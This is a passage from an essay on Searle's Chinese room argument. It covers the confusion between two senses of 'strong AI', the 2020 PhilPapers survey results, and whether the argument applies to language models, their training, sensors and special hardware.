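The first step uses "strong AI" in Searle's sense and the second uses it in Kurzweil's, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Writers can avoid the problem by defining the term where they use it, or by leaving it out, as in "Searle argued that running the right program is not enough for a mind."

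The two meanings are easy to confuse partly because some people, including Kurzweil, think that ability and understanding go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his view that if a system displays the apparent capacity to understand Chinese, "it would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". He accused Searle of contradicting himself by describing a machine that speaks Chinese but doesn't understand it. On Kurzweil's view, a machine with human-level ability would also be strong AI in Searle's sense. Searle's example is an argument against this substantial claim about minds, and using one name for both kinds of AI can't settle whether the claim is true.

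Readers might make a similar mistake by taking the Chinese room as a refutation of an older claim in AI research, which also says that something is sufficient. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system, such as a digital computer, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The proposal is about intelligent *action*, and the man in the room answers questions in Chinese as intelligently as anyone could ask, so his failure to understand Chinese is no evidence against it.

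### Whether the argument limits what AI can do

Searle stipulates that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A computer whose answers become equally good has only met this starting assumption, so its success can neither refute nor confirm the argument. A computer's failures don't support the argument either, because the man in the story never gives bad answers.

Cole updated the examples of AI in his overviews without needing to change the story of the room. In 2004 his examples of what AI could do were beating the world chess champion and holding conversations. By 2015 he had added Apple's assistant Siri and a win on the television quiz show *Jeopardy*. In 2026 he wrote about language models that compose poems and pass exams for entry to graduate schools and the professions.

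In all three versions, Cole remarked that experience shows that such activities require understanding. This is a natural thing to think, but if we combine it with Searle's opinion of computers, we get a bad prediction:

1. Passing a difficult exam requires understanding.
2. Computers understand nothing.
3. Therefore computers can't pass difficult exams.

Computers do pass these tests, so at least one of the premises is false. Kurzweil would reject the premise that computers can't understand. Searle would reject the premise that passing requires understanding, since he described someone who gives perfect answers without understanding the questions. People who cite the Chinese room to predict that AI will fail at some task therefore rely on a premise that the room is supposed to refute.

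According to Wikipedia, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argued that the room can't simulate all the abilities of a digital computer, such as determining the current time. If someone passes in the Chinese for "What time is it?", the man can't answer from the rule book alone. But if we put a clock in the room and its readings reached him as more symbols, he would give the right time without knowing that anyone had asked for it.

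Progress in AI does affect the argument in one way, by making the story's assumption about programs much more plausible. A critic in 1980 could doubt that any set of rules would ever produce such good answers, and could dismiss the story as a fantasy. That is harder now that programs hold fluent conversations in Chinese, though the story is still unrealistic about what one man could do by hand.

### What philosophers said in 2020

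The PhilPapers Survey asked academic philosophers about the Chinese room and, separately, about conscious AI. The organizers invited 7,685 philosophers in the autumn of 2020, and 1,785 completed the survey. In the PhilPapers discussion document, the question reads "Chinese room: understands or doesn't understand?" SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) reported that 67 percent answered that it doesn't understand and 18 percent that it does. These figures include people who only leaned toward an answer.

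Another question was about which groups have at least some conscious members, including current and future AI systems. Only 3 percent accepted that some current AI systems were conscious, according to SelfAwarePatterns, but 39 percent accepted it for future ones. Before the survey, Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, had asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the figure for future systems. Their combined estimate was 52.7 percent, and the result was 39.19 percent.

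If philosophers thought that the room's failure to understand ruled out conscious AI, nobody should have given both of these answers:

- The Chinese room doesn't understand.
- Some future AI systems will be conscious.

But 67 percent and 39 percent add up to 106 percent. If the same people had answered both questions, between 6 and 39 percent of them must have given both answers. If the answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 26 percent.

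Overlapping but different groups answered the two questions. Both were among sixty additional questions, each of which the organizers put to a random sixth of the respondents. Other respondents could choose to answer them too, and most additional questions reached about 1,100 people. The percentages leave out anyone who skipped the question or did not know enough about it. Because the groups differed, an excess of 6 points is only modest evidence that some philosophers distinguish the two questions. Finding out how many do would require comparing individual respondents' answers.

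Even a philosopher who gave both answers would not contradict Searle. The question about future AI could cover artificial brains made of something new, because it did not specify ordinary computers running programs. It was also about consciousness, whereas the other question was about understanding.

The 67 percent of philosophers who said that the room doesn't understand Chinese may not all accept the Chinese room argument, so it would also be a mistake to report that 67 percent accept it. The Churchlands, for example, agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese but rejected the argument. The survey's figures on theories of consciousness suggest that their position isn't unusual. SelfAwarePatterns gives 33 percent for functionalism, nearly twice the share who said that the room understands, so many functionalists apparently didn't think that their theory required that answer.

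The question also did not specify who or what in the room might understand. In PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, one respondent chose neither option and wrote in "Systems view". Someone else with the same opinion could have chosen "understands", meaning the whole system, or "doesn't understand", meaning the man.

### Language models

A large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, produces text one small piece at a time. It turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with billions of stored numbers, mostly by multiplying and adding. The result is a probability for each possible next piece. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Before the model goes into use, another program trains it by repeatedly adjusting the stored numbers until the model predicts existing text well.

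With enough time and paper, a person could do all of a language model's multiplying and adding by hand. The person might then produce a good answer in Chinese without understanding it, so Searle's argument applies to language models as directly as it did to Schank's story program. Many writers agree that it applies but disagree about what it proves.

In her obituary of Searle, Awwad wrote that the argument can be applied to language models, "which despite their linguistic sophistication operate without genuine understanding". The argument does apply to them, because it is about every program. But the claim that they lack understanding is about existing systems, so it also requires the premise that nothing besides their programs could produce understanding. Awwad also thought that Searle would probably have seen today's AI as impressive symbol manipulation without awareness. She is probably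 right, given what he said about the computers he knew.

According to the subtitle of Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), Searle's work on intentionality and the Chinese room reveals "the differences between AI computation and human thought". The subtitle compares two processes, which is better than comparing computers with people. If the argument succeeds, it does show that they differ, because computation can occur without thought. It doesn't show what thought involves besides computation, which Searle admitted he didn't know, or that a machine doing the computation isn't also thinking.

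Before it discusses language models, a French overview, *La Chinese Room à l'ère des Large Language Models* (2025), wrongly defines strong AI as the view that a well-designed program *can* really think. If that were Searle's target, refuting it would mean that no program can think, and a reader would naturally apply this to every language model. An accurate definition would be that anything that runs the right program thereby thinks. The overview also describes the brain's causal powers as biological properties, such as the electrical and chemical activity of neurons. Those may be the properties that matter in people, but Searle did not limit the relevant powers to biology.

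The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel covers these questions in separate chapters of *AI and Consciousness* (2026), one on the Turing test and the Chinese room and another on whether it matters that brains are biological. He thinks advanced AI systems might be as conscious as people within five to thirty years, but that nobody, including experts, knows whether they will be. A supporter of the Chinese room argument can agree with him, since the argument allows that a system could be conscious for some reason other than its program.

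Writers also need to say what they think doesn't understand. The term "language model" could refer to a file of numbers, the computers that run it, or the character that users seem to be talking to. Cole's 2026 version mentions ChatGPT and video-game characters as familiar examples of virtual agents. Someone who says "ChatGPT doesn't understand" may mean the hardware. A supporter of the virtual mind reply could agree with that and still say that the character understands.

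### What training changes

Schank's group wrote their program's rules by hand, while nobody writes a language model's stored numbers by hand. This matters less to Searle's argument than one might expect, because he allowed the man any program and didn't say where it had to come from.

The man's rule book in the Chinese room could include rules for changing itself. One rule might tell him to increase a certain number whenever a certain squiggle follows another. Training a language model is a much larger process of the same sort, and the man could carry it out without learning what the squiggles mean. This is a reply to the objection that the rule book never changes, while a model learns. P. Kugel's "The Chinese room is a trick" (2004) makes a similar objection, which assumes that the room can't use its Chinese inputs to change its English program.

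It's also debatable whether numbers of this kind are symbols. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson argued that the individual numbers in such systems have no specific meaning and work more like samples from a changing signal. He thought this was not symbol processing in Newell and Simon's sense. But a digital computer still handles each number by fixed rules, whatever the number stands for, and that is all Searle meant by "formal". If the numbers have no meaning of their own, that gives little support to the claim that there is meaning in the machine.

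Training gives critics a new argument about where a model's symbols might get their meaning, because the text comes from people who meant something by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early version of this point. Some critics said that the symbols in the room are Chinese writing, so they have a meaning whether or not the man knows it. Searle replied that the room has only derived intentionality, like a sentence in a book, which is about something only because of its writers and readers. A person's belief has intrinsic intentionality, meaning that it is about something without needing a reader.

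The philosopher Thomas Nagel said something similar about language models in *Thomas Nagel*, a 2026 interview for Avvenire. He thinks the meanings of the models' sentences are in the minds of the people who read them and the people who wrote the training texts. He sees no reason to attribute consciousness to these models as long as they work as they do now. In his view, a statement is evidence of a mental state only if the speaker learned to apply words to the world through lived experience.

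Nagel wasn't applying the Chinese room argument, and his claim differs from Searle's in two ways. Nagel argues from how the models learned language, while Searle argues from the fact that programs are formal. Nagel also claims only that we have no reason to think the models are conscious, so they could still be conscious. It would be wrong to report either philosopher as saying that language models can't be conscious.

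Other philosophers think training may already have given the models meaningful states. In 2024 Goldstein and Levinstein argued that language models have internal representations of the world that satisfy several philosophical theories of representation. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Searle would object that a man could do the same arithmetic and understand nothing. This objection works only if any understanding the arithmetic produced would belong to the man, which defenders of the systems and virtual mind replies deny. The dispute over language models therefore also depends on whether those replies succeed.

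### What sensors and special hardware change

Many recent systems handle images and sound as well as text, and engineers can connect a model to a robot. This raises the same questions as the robot reply. If the system needs contact with real objects to understand, the program alone is not enough.

Sensors make more difference to Nagel's objection that language models have no life in the real world. A robot that learned the word "hot" by touching stoves would have learned to apply the word to the world, which is part of what he requires. It is harder to say whether the robot learned this through *lived experience*, since that seems to require that it was already conscious.

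The argument is least informative about special hardware. Suppose a company runs the same program, a language model, on an ordinary data center and on a new device that duplicates whatever in neurons produces understanding. Both machines give the same answers. If only the new device understood them, the difference would have to come from the hardware, as Searle's argument would lead us to expect. If neither or both understood, the argument could still be sound, as long as any understanding came from something besides the program. The company therefore can't use the argument to determine which of its machines understands, if either does.
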